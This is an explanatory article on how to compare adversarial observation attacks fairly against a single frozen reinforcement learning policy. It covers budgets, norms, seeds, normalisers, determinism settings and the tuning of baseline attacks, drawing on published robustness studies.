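# Comparing adversarial attackers fairly against a fixed trained policy

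## What it means for one attacker to be stronger than another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the agent's decisions. These trained agents can fail badly when someone slightly alters what they observe, and since 2017 researchers have published many methods, called adversarial attacks, for finding the alterations that do the most harm. People who build agents use these attacks as tests, and they want to know which of two attacks is stronger because a weak attack makes a fragile agent look safe.

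To compare two attacks, an experimenter can run each against the same agent and see which one leaves it with the lower score. But the score also varies for reasons unrelated to the attack, and an experiment that ignores them can rank the two attacks by chance.

### One task, and the terms it needs

InvertedPendulum is a standard simulated control task. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. At each step the agent receives four numbers that give the cart's position, the pole's angle and how fast each is changing. The *policy*, written π, is the trained function that maps those numbers to a push. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state until the pole falls or 1,000 steps have passed. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step with the pole up. The *return* is the total reward in one episode, so it is at most 1,000.

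An *attacker* ν is a procedure that interferes during the episode to lower the return. The *victim* is the trained policy under attack, with its weights frozen. In the most common setting, the attacker changes only the observation. If the true state is s, the victim acts on ν(s), while the simulator continues from s.

The problem would be trivial if the attacker could change observations without limit, so experimenters set a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each number in the observation may change by at most ε. The budget is part of the *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may see and change and what resources it may use. The victim's return with no attacker present is its *clean return*.

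*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports three attacks on a pendulum policy, all with an ℓ∞ budget that let them shift each observed number by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation in ordinary running. Random noise and an established attack guided by the agent's own value estimates both left the return at 1,000, the same as with no attack. The third attack lowered it to 92. Testing only the first two would have wrongly suggested that perturbations of this size could not hurt the policy.

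### The kinds of attacker

Random noise is the simplest attacker and serves as a baseline. It draws a perturbation from within the budget without using any information about the victim.

Gradient attacks use the victim's network. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classification and applied it to agents playing Atari games. The method computes how a loss L changes with each input number x, then moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

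η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

η is the perturbation, and L measures how far the policy's output is from putting all its weight on its currently preferred action. Raising L pushes the policy away from that action. FGSM takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the perturbation within the budget.

However, a changed action is not necessarily a worse one. Critic-based attacks try to address this with a network, the critic, that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in state s. The attack searches for a false observation ŝ that triggers the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. If the critic's estimates are poor, they guide the search poorly. Robust Sarsa, the attack that broke the pendulum policy, trains a new critic on the frozen victim's behaviour and penalises estimates that change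 sharply when the action changes slightly. When Zhang and colleagues left out that penalty, the pendulum's return stayed at 1,000. Their paper also introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which needs no critic and looks for the observation that changes the victim's action the most.

Learned attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output a perturbation at every step, clips the perturbation to the budget, and rewards the network with the negative of the victim's reward. This training doesn't need the victim's gradients, only the ability to run the victim many times. Attackers can differ in the behavior they cause as well as in how much reward they take away. On two simulated walking robots, the Robust Sarsa attack made the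 victim stop moving, while the learned attacker made it move backwards and collect negative reward.

An attacker can also be an opponent in a game. The 2021 paper describes an adversary, trained by Gleave and colleagues, that acts in the victim's environment and so changes what the victim sees without tampering with its sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), makes a corresponding distinction between altering observations and altering the dynamics of the environment. Altered dynamics can harm the victim without changing its decision, which a false observation cannot do.

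### Strength as an expected return

All of these attackers can be put on one scale. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of the fixed policy π when attacker ν interferes:

J(π, ν) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step of the episode. The expectation runs over everything random in an episode, including where it starts. Attacker A is stronger than attacker B against π if J(π, A) < J(π, B). (Conventions vary: Schott and colleagues use J for an expected cost, so in their notation the adversary pushes it up.)

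Under this definition, an attacker's strength depends on the victim, the task and the budget, so two attackers may rank differently against another victim. The definition also averages over episodes, so an attacker that ruins one episode in twenty and leaves the rest alone counts as weak, even though it may be alarming.

### The strongest attacker for a fixed policy

Attacks on observations have a maximum strength against a fixed victim, because freezing the victim turns the attacker's task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the next state, and a reward. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the attacker's task against a fixed policy can be written as such a process. The states are the true states of the environment, and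 the attacker's "action" in state s is its choice of a false observation ŝ from the set B(s) that the budget allows. The transition probabilities combine the victim's response to ŝ with the environment's response to the victim, and the attacker's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. Under mild conditions this process has a deterministic optimal policy, which is the strongest possible attacker.

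The victim's value under this attacker, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words: for each false observation the attacker could supply, take the actions the victim would choose, the states those actions would lead to, the immediate reward R and the value of what follows, discounted by a factor γ just below 1; then keep the lowest total. Starting from any guess at V and applying the right-hand side over and over shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ each time, so the procedure settles on one answer. It works only because π does not change. If the victim went on learning, the transition probabilities would shift under the attacker. (The theory uses discounted returns, while experiments usually report plain sums, so an attacker that is optimal for one may fall slightly short on the other.)

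Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had independently arrived at the same formulation. They call gradient attacks a first-order approximation to the optimal attack, because such attacks work from the unperturbed policy and do not optimise over whole trajectories.

In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix conflict with its values for S2 and S3, but the values fit the rules given here.) The best policy moves in S1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

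An attacker that can substitute any state for any other reduces the victim's return from 100 to 0. When the true state is S1, it supplies S2, so the victim stays and earns nothing. When the true state is S2 or S3, it supplies S1, so the victim moves and again earns nothing. The table adds three weaker attackers on the same victim. Their values follow from the same rules, though the paper does not discuss them as attackers.

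| Attacker | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Supplies one of the three states at random | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Interferes only in S1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Interferes only in S2 and S3 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker in the third row interferes only in S1. When episodes start there, it is as strong as any attacker can be. When they start in S2 or S3, it does nothing, and the attacker in the fourth row is much stronger. The ranking of these two attackers depends on where episodes begin, so two laboratories using different starting states could report opposite rankings and both be right. Only the optimal attacker is at least as strong as every other attacker from every state.

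The comparison depends just as much on the victim. All attackers tie against an agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or move, because it earns 50 from every state with or without an attacker.

### Why every real attacker gives only an upper bound

Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a walking robot with a hundred-odd continuous readings. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues trains a neural network to approximate the solution, and puts the word "optimal" in quotation marks for that reason. What survives is an inequality. If ν* is the strongest attacker within the budget, then for any other attacker ν within the same budget

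J(π, ν*) ≤ J(π, ν)

The left side is the victim's worst-case return, which a safety test is meant to find. The right side is what an experiment can estimate. Each attack therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. The pendulum's worst-case return was at most 92 all along, not 1,000, but the first two attacks were too weak to reveal this.

In Russo and Proutiere's experiments on MountainCar, stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. In this task, an underpowered car has to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step, for at most 200 steps. The policy's return averaged −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under a gradient attack, and −163.2 or −173.6 under their learned attacker, depending on how they trained it. Since no episode can score below −200, the worst-case average return lies between −200 and −173.6, sampling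 error aside.

MountainCar has a floor on return by construction, but in other environments a floor has to be proved, which is hard. The 2020 paper bounds the loss by a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that the budget permits, but with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is about 19,800. In the three-state example, where an agent can lose at most 100, the bound is informative only if no permitted perturbation moves the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. For some networks, it is possible to certify instead that no permitted perturbation changes the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues did this for every frame of their test episodes with a specially trained agent for the Atari game Pong, so no permitted attack can lower its return from those starting conditions. Their agent for another Atari game, RoadRunner, also lost nothing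 to a 50-step PGD attack, but they could certify only 47.5% of its actions. The attack's failure therefore doesn't establish whether the agent's worst-case return equals its clean return or is far below it.

### What else moves a measured return

J(π, ν) is an expectation, which an experiment estimates by averaging over a limited number of episodes. Several things besides the choice of attacker affect that average.

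If attacker A is run on one trained policy and attacker B on another, the difference in their results may come from the victims' weights rather than from the attackers. Huang and colleagues point out that even a network's random initialisation affects which states and actions it encounters in training, so two policies trained for the same task can differ significantly.

The episode then begins from a starting state, usually a random one, and the environment may add noise as it runs. The victim may also add noise, because some training algorithms produce policies that sample each action from a probability distribution, while others produce policies that always choose the same action for the same observation. When the victim samples its actions, two runs from the same starting state can diverge at the first step.

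Attackers are also a source of randomness. Noise attacks are random by design. MAD has to add random noise to its search because its gradient is exactly zero at the unperturbed observation, and the search would otherwise never leave that point. Learned attackers also vary because training starts from random weights and can produce a stronger or weaker attacker. The 10-point gap between the two MountainCar attackers came from changing how a single method explored during training.

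A single episode is poor evidence of an attacker's strength. The MountainCar victim's best episode took 81 steps under the gradient attack and also under one of the learned attackers, compared with 82 steps with no attacker.

Averages over a few episodes vary less than single episodes, but they still vary a lot. Suppose a researcher runs the same attacker under two names, for 10 episodes each, with separate random seeds (the numbers that start the simulator's random draws). Huang and colleagues also averaged ten episodes for each result. Suppose single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 800, which is close to the values in the 2021 paper for the one-legged robot Hopper under several attacks. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 800 × √(2/10), or about 358 points. If the averages are roughly normal, they will differ by at least that much about a third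 of the time, and one copy of the attacker will look clearly stronger than the other.

More episodes lower this figure, but slowly. With 50 episodes each, the number used in the 2021 paper, the same calculation still gives 160 points. On one of that paper's Hopper agents, random noise and MAD are only 58 points apart.

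## Keeping the attacked policy and everything around it identical

Papers often describe a victim by its training algorithm and task, such as "PPO on Hopper" (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used training algorithm). This doesn't identify a single policy, because every training run produces a different one. *Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for the agent produced by one set of hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm) and one random seed. Two attackers have to face the same seeded model, loaded from the same file.

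### What goes wrong when each attacker gets its own victim

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much policies trained with the same algorithm differ. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout and first removed every source of randomness from training, until five runs produced identical networks with an average score of 146.7. They then restored one source at a time, training five networks for each and averaging every network's score over 100 episodes. When only the initial weights varied, the final scores averaged 108.6 with a standard deviation of 47.4, or 44% of the mean. The standard deviation was still 12% of the mean when only rounding in the graphics processor (GPU) varied. Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread, but both figures are large compared with the effects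 that attack papers report.

Suppose an attacker halves the return of a policy one standard deviation above the mean of 108.6. That policy still scores 78, while a policy one standard deviation below the mean scores 61 with no attacker. An experimenter who retrained the policy for each attacker could therefore rank an attacker that does nothing above one that halves the return.

Subtracting each victim's clean return only partly solves the problem, because policies trained with the same algorithm also differ in how much a given attacker can hurt them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), agents trained alongside a single adversary did well against that adversary but not against adversaries from training runs with other seeds. The gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary victims, because these agents had trained against their own adversary. Still,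 every run used the same algorithm, and which adversaries could hurt an agent depended on the seed.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) avoid the confound in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. For each training method, they run eight attacks on the model from the median seed, with twenty episodes per attack. Their PPO agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has a clean return of 5,917. The return falls to 5,674 under random noise, 3,821 under MAD and −128 under the strongest learned attacker. Training luck can't explain these differences because all the figures come from the same set of weights.

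### What belongs to the policy besides its weights

The weight file holds only part of the function that maps observations to actions. Several layers of code, called wrappers, usually sit between the simulator and the network and rescale, clip or combine observations. Changing a wrapper changes the attacked policy even if every weight stays the same.

The observation normaliser causes more trouble than any other wrapper. It subtracts a mean from each observed number and divides by a standard deviation, so that the network's inputs have similar scales. Many implementations do this, although publications do not always mention it, according to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), and some then clip the result to a fixed range. The mean and standard deviation come from training, so an experimenter has to load them along with the weights.

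The normalisation statistics also have to stop changing. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) distinguishes fixed normalisation from online normalisation, in which the statistics are updated from the observations the policy encounters. In Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, the normalisation wrapper updates the mean and variance at every step and reset unless the user switches this off. As *SimBa* (2024) notes, identical observations then get different normalised values depending on when they arrive.

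### A normaliser that keeps updating under attack

Take a robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, and look at one joint angle. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Over a million steps of training the angle had a standard deviation of 0.10 radians. Attacker A makes the robot thrash about, which raises the standard deviation to 0.40 and leaves the mean where it was. After 50 attacked episodes, an updating normaliser has pooled the two:

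√[(1,000,000 × 0.10² + 50,000 × 0.40²) / 1,050,000] ≈ 0.131

The effect on the attack budget ε depends on its units. Some researchers set ε on the normalised scale, as Zhang and colleagues did when they let an attacker shift each reading by 0.3 of its standard deviation, while others use the simulator's own units. The table shows the effect in both cases, and in a third where someone forgets to load the saved statistics and a new normaliser learns only from attacked episodes.

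| Normaliser | Standard deviation in use | Network's input when the angle is 0.10 rad from its mean | Real shift allowed by a normalised ε of 0.3 | Shift at the network's input from a raw ε of 0.03 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.030 rad | 0.30 |
| Updating, after 50 attacked episodes | 0.131 | 0.76 | 0.039 rad | 0.23 |
| New, attacked episodes only | 0.400 | 0.25 | 0.120 rad | 0.08 |

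In the second row the victim has changed, because the network now receives 0.76 instead of the 1.00 it was trained on. The attack budget has changed too. A budget set on the normalised scale now lets the attacker shift the real reading by 31% more, while a budget set on the raw scale produces a perturbation about a quarter smaller at the network's input. If attacker B runs next, it attacks a different victim under a different budget than A did, so running B first could reverse the result.

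Where the attack sits in the code also matters. Gymnasium's wrapper updates its statistics before it normalises, so an attack on raw observations feeds false readings into those statistics. An iterative attack such as PGD could do more damage if it passed each trial observation through the wrapper.

*NASDAQ* (2026) proposes a normaliser for training that leaves out episodes with abnormally low returns. Here, attackers would still face different victims, because the normaliser would include a mild attacker's episodes in its statistics but discard those of a highly damaging one. Freezing the statistics keeps the victim the same for every attacker.

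### Action choice, memory and the rules of the episode

Dropout and batch normalisation layers behave differently in training and in use. During training, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each input using statistics of the batch it arrives in. Both need to be switched explicitly to evaluation mode. Otherwise, dropout adds noise to the victim's decisions, and batch normalisation makes each decision depend on the other observations in the batch. Lightrun's *Unexpected behaviour when predicting with batch norm and dropout* reproduces a bug report in which a user found that Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of training algorithms, did not appear to switch to evaluation mode when predicting.

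The evaluator also has to choose whether the victim samples its actions or acts greedily, always taking the most probable action. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the better of two actions from 0.51 to 0.49. A greedy victim now makes the wrong choice every time, but a sampling victim makes it only 2 percentage points more often. This choice can therefore change which attacker looks stronger.

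People disagree about whether the policy should sample its actions or play greedily. In *Training mean reward vs. evaluation mean rewward*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library Ray, one respondent advises that a policy trained with sampled actions should keep sampling, because it will perform best that way. Nagarajan and colleagues chose greedy play so that any difference between two agents came from their networks alone. Either setting works for comparing attackers, as long as every attacker faces the same one, but using the setting behind the published clean return makes the result easier to check. In a deterministic simulator, 100 greedy episodes from the same starting state are identical. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this by opening each of their 100 episodes with a different fixed sequence of actions.

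Some victims also have a memory, called the recurrent state, that passes from one step to the next. It has to start from the same value in every episode. A gradient attack may query the network ten times within a single step, and if it queries the live victim, each query can advance the memory. Querying a copy instead prevents this. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), the attacker clones the victim's value network into a separate agent and computes its perturbations there.

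Atari agents have a simpler kind of memory. A frame-stacking wrapper gives them the last few frames together so that they can see which way things are moving. Tekgul and Marchal object that earlier attacks altered the whole stack, including frames the agent had already stored. Attack code placed after the wrapper can alter a frame differently at each step while the frame remains in the stack, whereas code placed before the wrapper can alter each frame only once. The same ε therefore permits more interference after the wrapper than before it.

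The scale of the return depends on the rules of the episode. With a reward of 1 per step, halving the time limit halves the highest possible score. Definitions of an episode also vary. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) counted each life in an Atari game as an episode. Qbert gives the player four lives, so 100 games made 400 episodes. Counting whole games instead would make the reported returns about four times as high for the same play.

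Reward scaling can hide the damage an attacker does. Gymnasium has a wrapper that rescales rewards to keep their variance roughly steady, and by default it too keeps updating. When an attacker shrinks the rewards, the wrapper gradually scales them up again, so the return should be the sum of the simulator's own unscaled rewards.

Different simulators can share the same task name. The first version of the standard Atari simulator was deterministic, but a later version can, with probability 0.25, repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose. Nagarajan and colleagues' agents averaged 29.0 on Breakout when they trained and played under that rule, compared with 146.7 in fully deterministic runs.

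| Setting | What to hold fixed | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normaliser | Saved mean, variance and clipping range, with updating off | The clean return changes after attacked episodes |
| Evaluation mode | On for the victim and for the attacker's copy | One observation, entered twice, gives two different outputs |
| Action choice | Greedy or sampled, as in the published result | The returns spread more or less widely than the published ones |
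| Recurrent state | Reset at the start of each episode | A seed's return depends on which episode came before |
| Frame stack and other wrappers | Same wrappers in the same order, same point of attack | Actions on saved observations differ from the original agent's |
| Episode rules | Time limit, and whether a life or a game counts | Episode lengths have a different maximum |
| Reward | Sum of unscaled rewards | Returns are off by a constant factor, or drift |
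| Simulator and libraries | Exact versions | The clean return is wrong although all the other settings match |

### Why the same seed can give different results

Even with all of this fixed, two runs with the same seed can differ. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and some of its routines add the parts in whatever order they finish.

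PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the deep learning library, warns that identical seeds may give different results on another release, on another platform, or on a GPU instead of a CPU. Runs on a single machine can differ too. Nvidia's cuDNN library, which carries out many of the network's calculations, may time several algorithms for inputs of a new size and keep the fastest. Timings vary, so it may pick a different algorithm on the next run.

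These small numerical differences are usually harmless to a frozen victim, because it doesn't learn from them. But when two actions have almost equal values, a change in the last digit can flip the greedy choice, and the two episodes diverge from that step on. Gradient attacks are more sensitive to them. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so if rounding turns a tiny positive number into a tiny negative one, the perturbation of that input jumps from +ε to −ε. PyTorch offers four routines for attention, a mechanism for weighing parts of the input against each other. Three of them are deterministic in the forward pass, which the victim uses, but not by default in the backward pass, which computes the attacker's gradients.

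PyTorch has settings that remove most of this variation, though they usually slow the code down. Switching off cuDNN's timing trials makes it choose the same algorithm every time, and a second setting makes that algorithm deterministic. A broader command replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones where they exist and otherwise stops with an error. It can also be set to warn instead of stopping, as in the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction. With that option on, according to PyTorch, the attention routines warn once and then run their nondeterministic code anyway. Stopping with an error is therefore safer for gradient attacks on networks that use attention.

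None of these settings guarantees identical results on different hardware. Nagarajan and colleagues ran one deterministic training program on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Each machine reproduced its own results exactly, but the two learning curves differed. According to *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), cuDNN can be expected to give bit-identical results only on GPUs with the same architecture and number of multiprocessors. An experimenter who needs several machines should therefore divide the seeds, not the attackers, among them and run every attacker's episode for a given seed on the same machine.

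*Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that reproducibility means a traceable experiment with measured variance, and that GPU runs need not match bit for bit. That is right for an average over many episodes, since rounding noise that affects both attackers equally favours neither. Exact repetition is mainly useful for finding bugs, because when runs should match exactly, any difference has a cause that someone can track down.

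To make the comparison traceable, a record should contain a hash of the checkpoint (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the saved weights file changes) and another of the normaliser's statistics. It should also list the wrappers in order, the seeds, the determinism settings, the versions of the simulator, libraries and GPU software, and the processor models. Recomputing both hashes from the loaded victim after the last attack shows whether its weights and normaliser stayed frozen. If the owner serves the model through an interface, there is no file to hash, and the model can change without notice.

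### Three tests before the first real attack

The first test is to reproduce the published clean return. How closely the result should match depends on how much returns vary between episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues report a clean return of 3,018 for their PPO agent on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 879 over twenty episodes. With another twenty episodes, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 278 points, so a result of 2,800 would be within normal variation. Their soft actor-critic agent scores 3,199 with a standard deviation of 1, so a result 10 points off for that agent means something is wrong.

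In another user's report on Lightrun, the agent, a simulated four-legged walker, scored 726 in an evaluation during training but 355 over 100 episodes after reloading, with standard deviations of 54 and 8. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The posted code wraps the environment in a new normaliser and then loads the saved one on top, so each observation seems to pass through both. This may be the cause, though the report doesn't establish it.

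If clean returns are low, the most likely cause is the normaliser, followed by the other wrappers and the simulator version. If everything in the user's setup is correct, the published number may be wrong, since two papers have reported different scores for the same agents. Comparing clean returns is a weak test on tasks with a maximum score. A pendulum policy can score 1,000 even with a slightly wrong normaliser, so users should also save some observations with the original agent's actions and check that the loaded victim produces the same actions.

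The second test is to run the same list of seeds twice, the second time in reverse order, and check that each seed gives an identical return. Reversing the order matters because a recurrent state or normaliser that carries over between episodes can produce the same errors in both runs if the order stays the same. If the returns for a seed differ, logs of both runs show the first step at which the episodes diverge. If the starting states differ, the simulator is probably unseeded. If the observations match but the actions don't, the likely causes are dropout, unseeded action sampling or an updating normaliser. A discrepancy that begins in the last decimal place suggests a hardware cause.

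The third test is the placebo attack, which runs the complete attack code with ε set to zero. The victim then receives its true observations, so the return for each seed should exactly match the clean return. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same check for simulated epidemics, using a vaccine with zero efficacy. If the program draws a random number to decide whether each dose works, every later event gets a different draw and the epidemic takes a different course. An attack that draws its noise from the simulator's random number generator shifts the simulator's later draws in the same way.

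A placebo can fail for other reasons even if the second test passed. The attack code may have put the network back into training mode, advanced its recurrent state, updated the normaliser with trial observations, or converted the observation to a lower precision. Comparing the victim's inputs at the first step where the runs differ narrows down the cause. If the inputs differ, the fault is in how the code handles observations. If the inputs match but the actions differ, the attack has changed the victim's internal state.

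The zero-budget placebo is a valid test only if the whole attack runs. Some programs skip the attack when the budget is zero, and then the placebo passes without testing anything. Most methods need no special treatment. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), for example, the PGD attack takes ten steps of size ε/10, so with a zero budget it still computes all ten gradients but leaves the observation unchanged.

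Fujimoto and colleagues ran frozen Atari agents on the same seeds with and without FGSM, starting the attack halfway through, and treated the unattacked run as what would have happened without the attack. That holds only if the attack code changes nothing except the observations. A placebo, which runs the attack code but leaves the observations unchanged, checks this by testing whether the results match a clean run. If runs can't be repeated exactly, repeated clean runs show how much returns normally vary, and the placebo's returns should differ from theirs by no more than that.

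Buffalo and colleagues caution that identical outcomes at ε = 0 do not prove the code correct. For example, this check would not reveal a budget in the wrong units, because the budget is still zero when ε is zero.

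## Giving each attacker the same permissions, budget and tuning

At ε = 0 all attackers tie, because none of them can change anything. Above zero, a gap in returns can reflect differences in access and tuning as well as in the attack method. For example, one attacker may read the victim's weights while another only observes its actions, or one may be the best of 150 training runs while another was run once on default settings.

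### What the budget has to specify

A value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each number in the observation separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an observation has n numbers, an ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them by ε at once, which is a change of ε√n in the ℓ2 norm. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 numbers in its observation, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 allows a change about 10.5 times as large, measured in the ℓ2 norm, as an ℓ2 budget of 0.15.

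The choice of norm can vary even within a paper. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses the ℓ∞ norm for simulated robots and the ℓ2 norm for Atari games. Its ℓ2 attack also multiplies each step by the square root of the number of inputs, so another laboratory's ℓ2 budget with the same numerical value may be on a different scale. Budgets also differ between papers that use the same norm. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set ε to 0.05, while Qiaoben and colleagues set it to 0.15, so copying a return from one paper into the other's table would make the comparison unfair.

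Some attacks have no ε. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tests policies that steer four agents across a small grid. Its gradient attacks have an ℓ∞ budget, but its other tests use Gaussian noise with a given standard deviation or corrupt inputs at a given rate. These tests are useful for evaluating a policy, but a ranking of the attackers would depend on which standard deviation someone chose to compare with which ε.

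How far an attacker can change an observation also depends on whether its code clips the result to valid values. Each cell in Ahmed's observations is 0 or 1, and the attack code clips the perturbed values to stay between those limits. An empty cell can therefore only increase and an occupied one only decrease, which gives the attacker half the range it would have without clipping. The simplest safeguard is to pass every attacker's output through the same function, which forces the observation back inside the budget and the valid range before it reaches the victim. The experimenter can also log the largest change at each step to catch a budget set in the wrong units.

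The budget should also cover the number of time steps at which an attacker may interfere. Qiaoben and colleagues separate attacks that interfere at every step from attacks that choose their steps, and they show that interfering at every step can weaken an attack. In one of their grid examples, the routes to the best and worst squares pass through the same square and turn right there. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action stops it from turning right, so the victim never reaches the worst square. An attacker that may interfere at every step should therefore also be allowed to leave steps alone. If one attacker may interfere at every step and another at only a quarter of them, the second has a smaller budget, whatever its ε. When the victim is a team of agents, the budget should also cover how many of them the attacker may target.

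### Access and cost

Attackers also differ in what they need from the victim and the environment. The table lists six attackers that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2021, followed by the attack that Qiaoben and colleagues introduced. The last column gives the number of versions trained for each comparison.

| Attacker | Uses the victim's gradients | What it needs beforehand | Versions trained |
|---|---|---|---|
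| Random noise | No | Nothing | None |
| MAD | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Critic attack | Yes | A critic | No search described |
| Snooping | No | An imitation of the victim, trained on 100 episodes of its behaviour | No search described |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | A new critic, trained on the victim's behaviour | 30, lowest return kept |
| Learned attacker | No | Training against the victim in the environment | 100 to 200, lowest return kept |
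| Two-stage attack | Yes | A deceptive policy, trained in the environment without the victim | 5, median kept |

The two-stage attack first trains a *deceptive policy* to collect as little reward as possible. At each step of the real episode, it then uses PGD to find a false observation that makes the victim's action probabilities resemble the deceptive policy's. Against one PPO agent per task, it reduced the victim's return more than the learned attacker did on Hopper (112 versus 637), Walker2d (−30 versus 880) and Ant (−841 versus −493), but less on HalfCheetah (−315 versus −658).

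The two-stage attack needs the victim's gradients, and the learned attacker needs to run the victim many times during training. These results support the claim that a user with both kinds of access would do more damage with the two-stage attack on three of the four tasks. They do not establish which method is better on equal terms, because neither attacker's permissions include the other's.

Attackers also differ in computing time per step. Ten-step PGD with five restarts computes 50 gradients for each observation, while a learned attacker runs its own network once. Qiaoben and colleagues report that generating their Atari perturbations took less than a minute with FGSM. With ten-step PGD, it took less than two minutes on three games and up to ten minutes on BeamRider. The difference doesn't matter in a simulator that waits for the attacker, but it would matter against a robot that acts many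 times a second.

### When unequal terms are fair

Unequal terms are legitimate when the claim is about access or cost. Snooping and MAD are a good pair for this purpose, because in the 2021 experiments they maximised the same loss. MAD computed it on the victim's own network and Snooping on an imitation, so the difference between them is roughly what access to the weights is worth. Against ordinary PPO agents, MAD left a return of 1,410 on Hopper and Snooping 2,234. On Ant the figures were 1,759 and 3,668. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah the two were within sampling error of each other, so an attacker without the weights lost nothing measurable there. (The imitation had the same architecture as the victim, so Snooping did assume some inside knowledge.)

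Unequal terms can also strengthen a conclusion. If the attacker with fewer permissions lowers the policy's return more, permissions cannot explain the result, whereas they may be the whole reason when the attacker with more permissions wins. Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker beat MAD on all four tasks without using gradients, which makes the result more impressive in terms of access. But it was also selected from at least 100 trained versions, while MAD had no such search, so the extra effort may explain the win.

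A curve is the clearest way to report unequal terms. Qiaoben and colleagues plot return against ε for each attacker, which shows whether one attacker is stronger at every budget or only at the one in the main table. A reader can also use the plot to compare the budgets that two attackers need to halve the victim's return. For learned attackers, the horizontal axis can be the number of environment steps used in training. That number should include discarded runs, so if each run takes a million steps, an attacker chosen as the best of 70 runs used 70 million.

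### How a baseline becomes weak by accident

Researchers usually know their own attack best and spend most of their time on it. They often run the baseline with default settings, several of which can make it weaker than readers would expect from its published description.

The step size in PGD is easy to get wrong. With ε = 0.15, ten steps of 0.01 can change an input by at most 0.10, so a third of the budget is out of reach. Random starts make the problem worse. Suppose PGD starts at a random point within the budget and takes ten steps of ε/10, and the best value for each input lies at one edge of its range. The steps cover a total distance of ε, but that edge can be up to 2ε away. Half of the inputs never reach it, and the average input ends at three quarters of the budget. Ahmed uses ten steps of 2ε/10, enough to cross the whole range from any start. Logging how many inputs end at the edge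 of their range reveals the problem quickly.

Random noise has a similar weakness. If it draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε, the average size of a change is only half the budget. Noise that moves every number by the full ε, up or down at random, is a tougher baseline and needs no extra computation.

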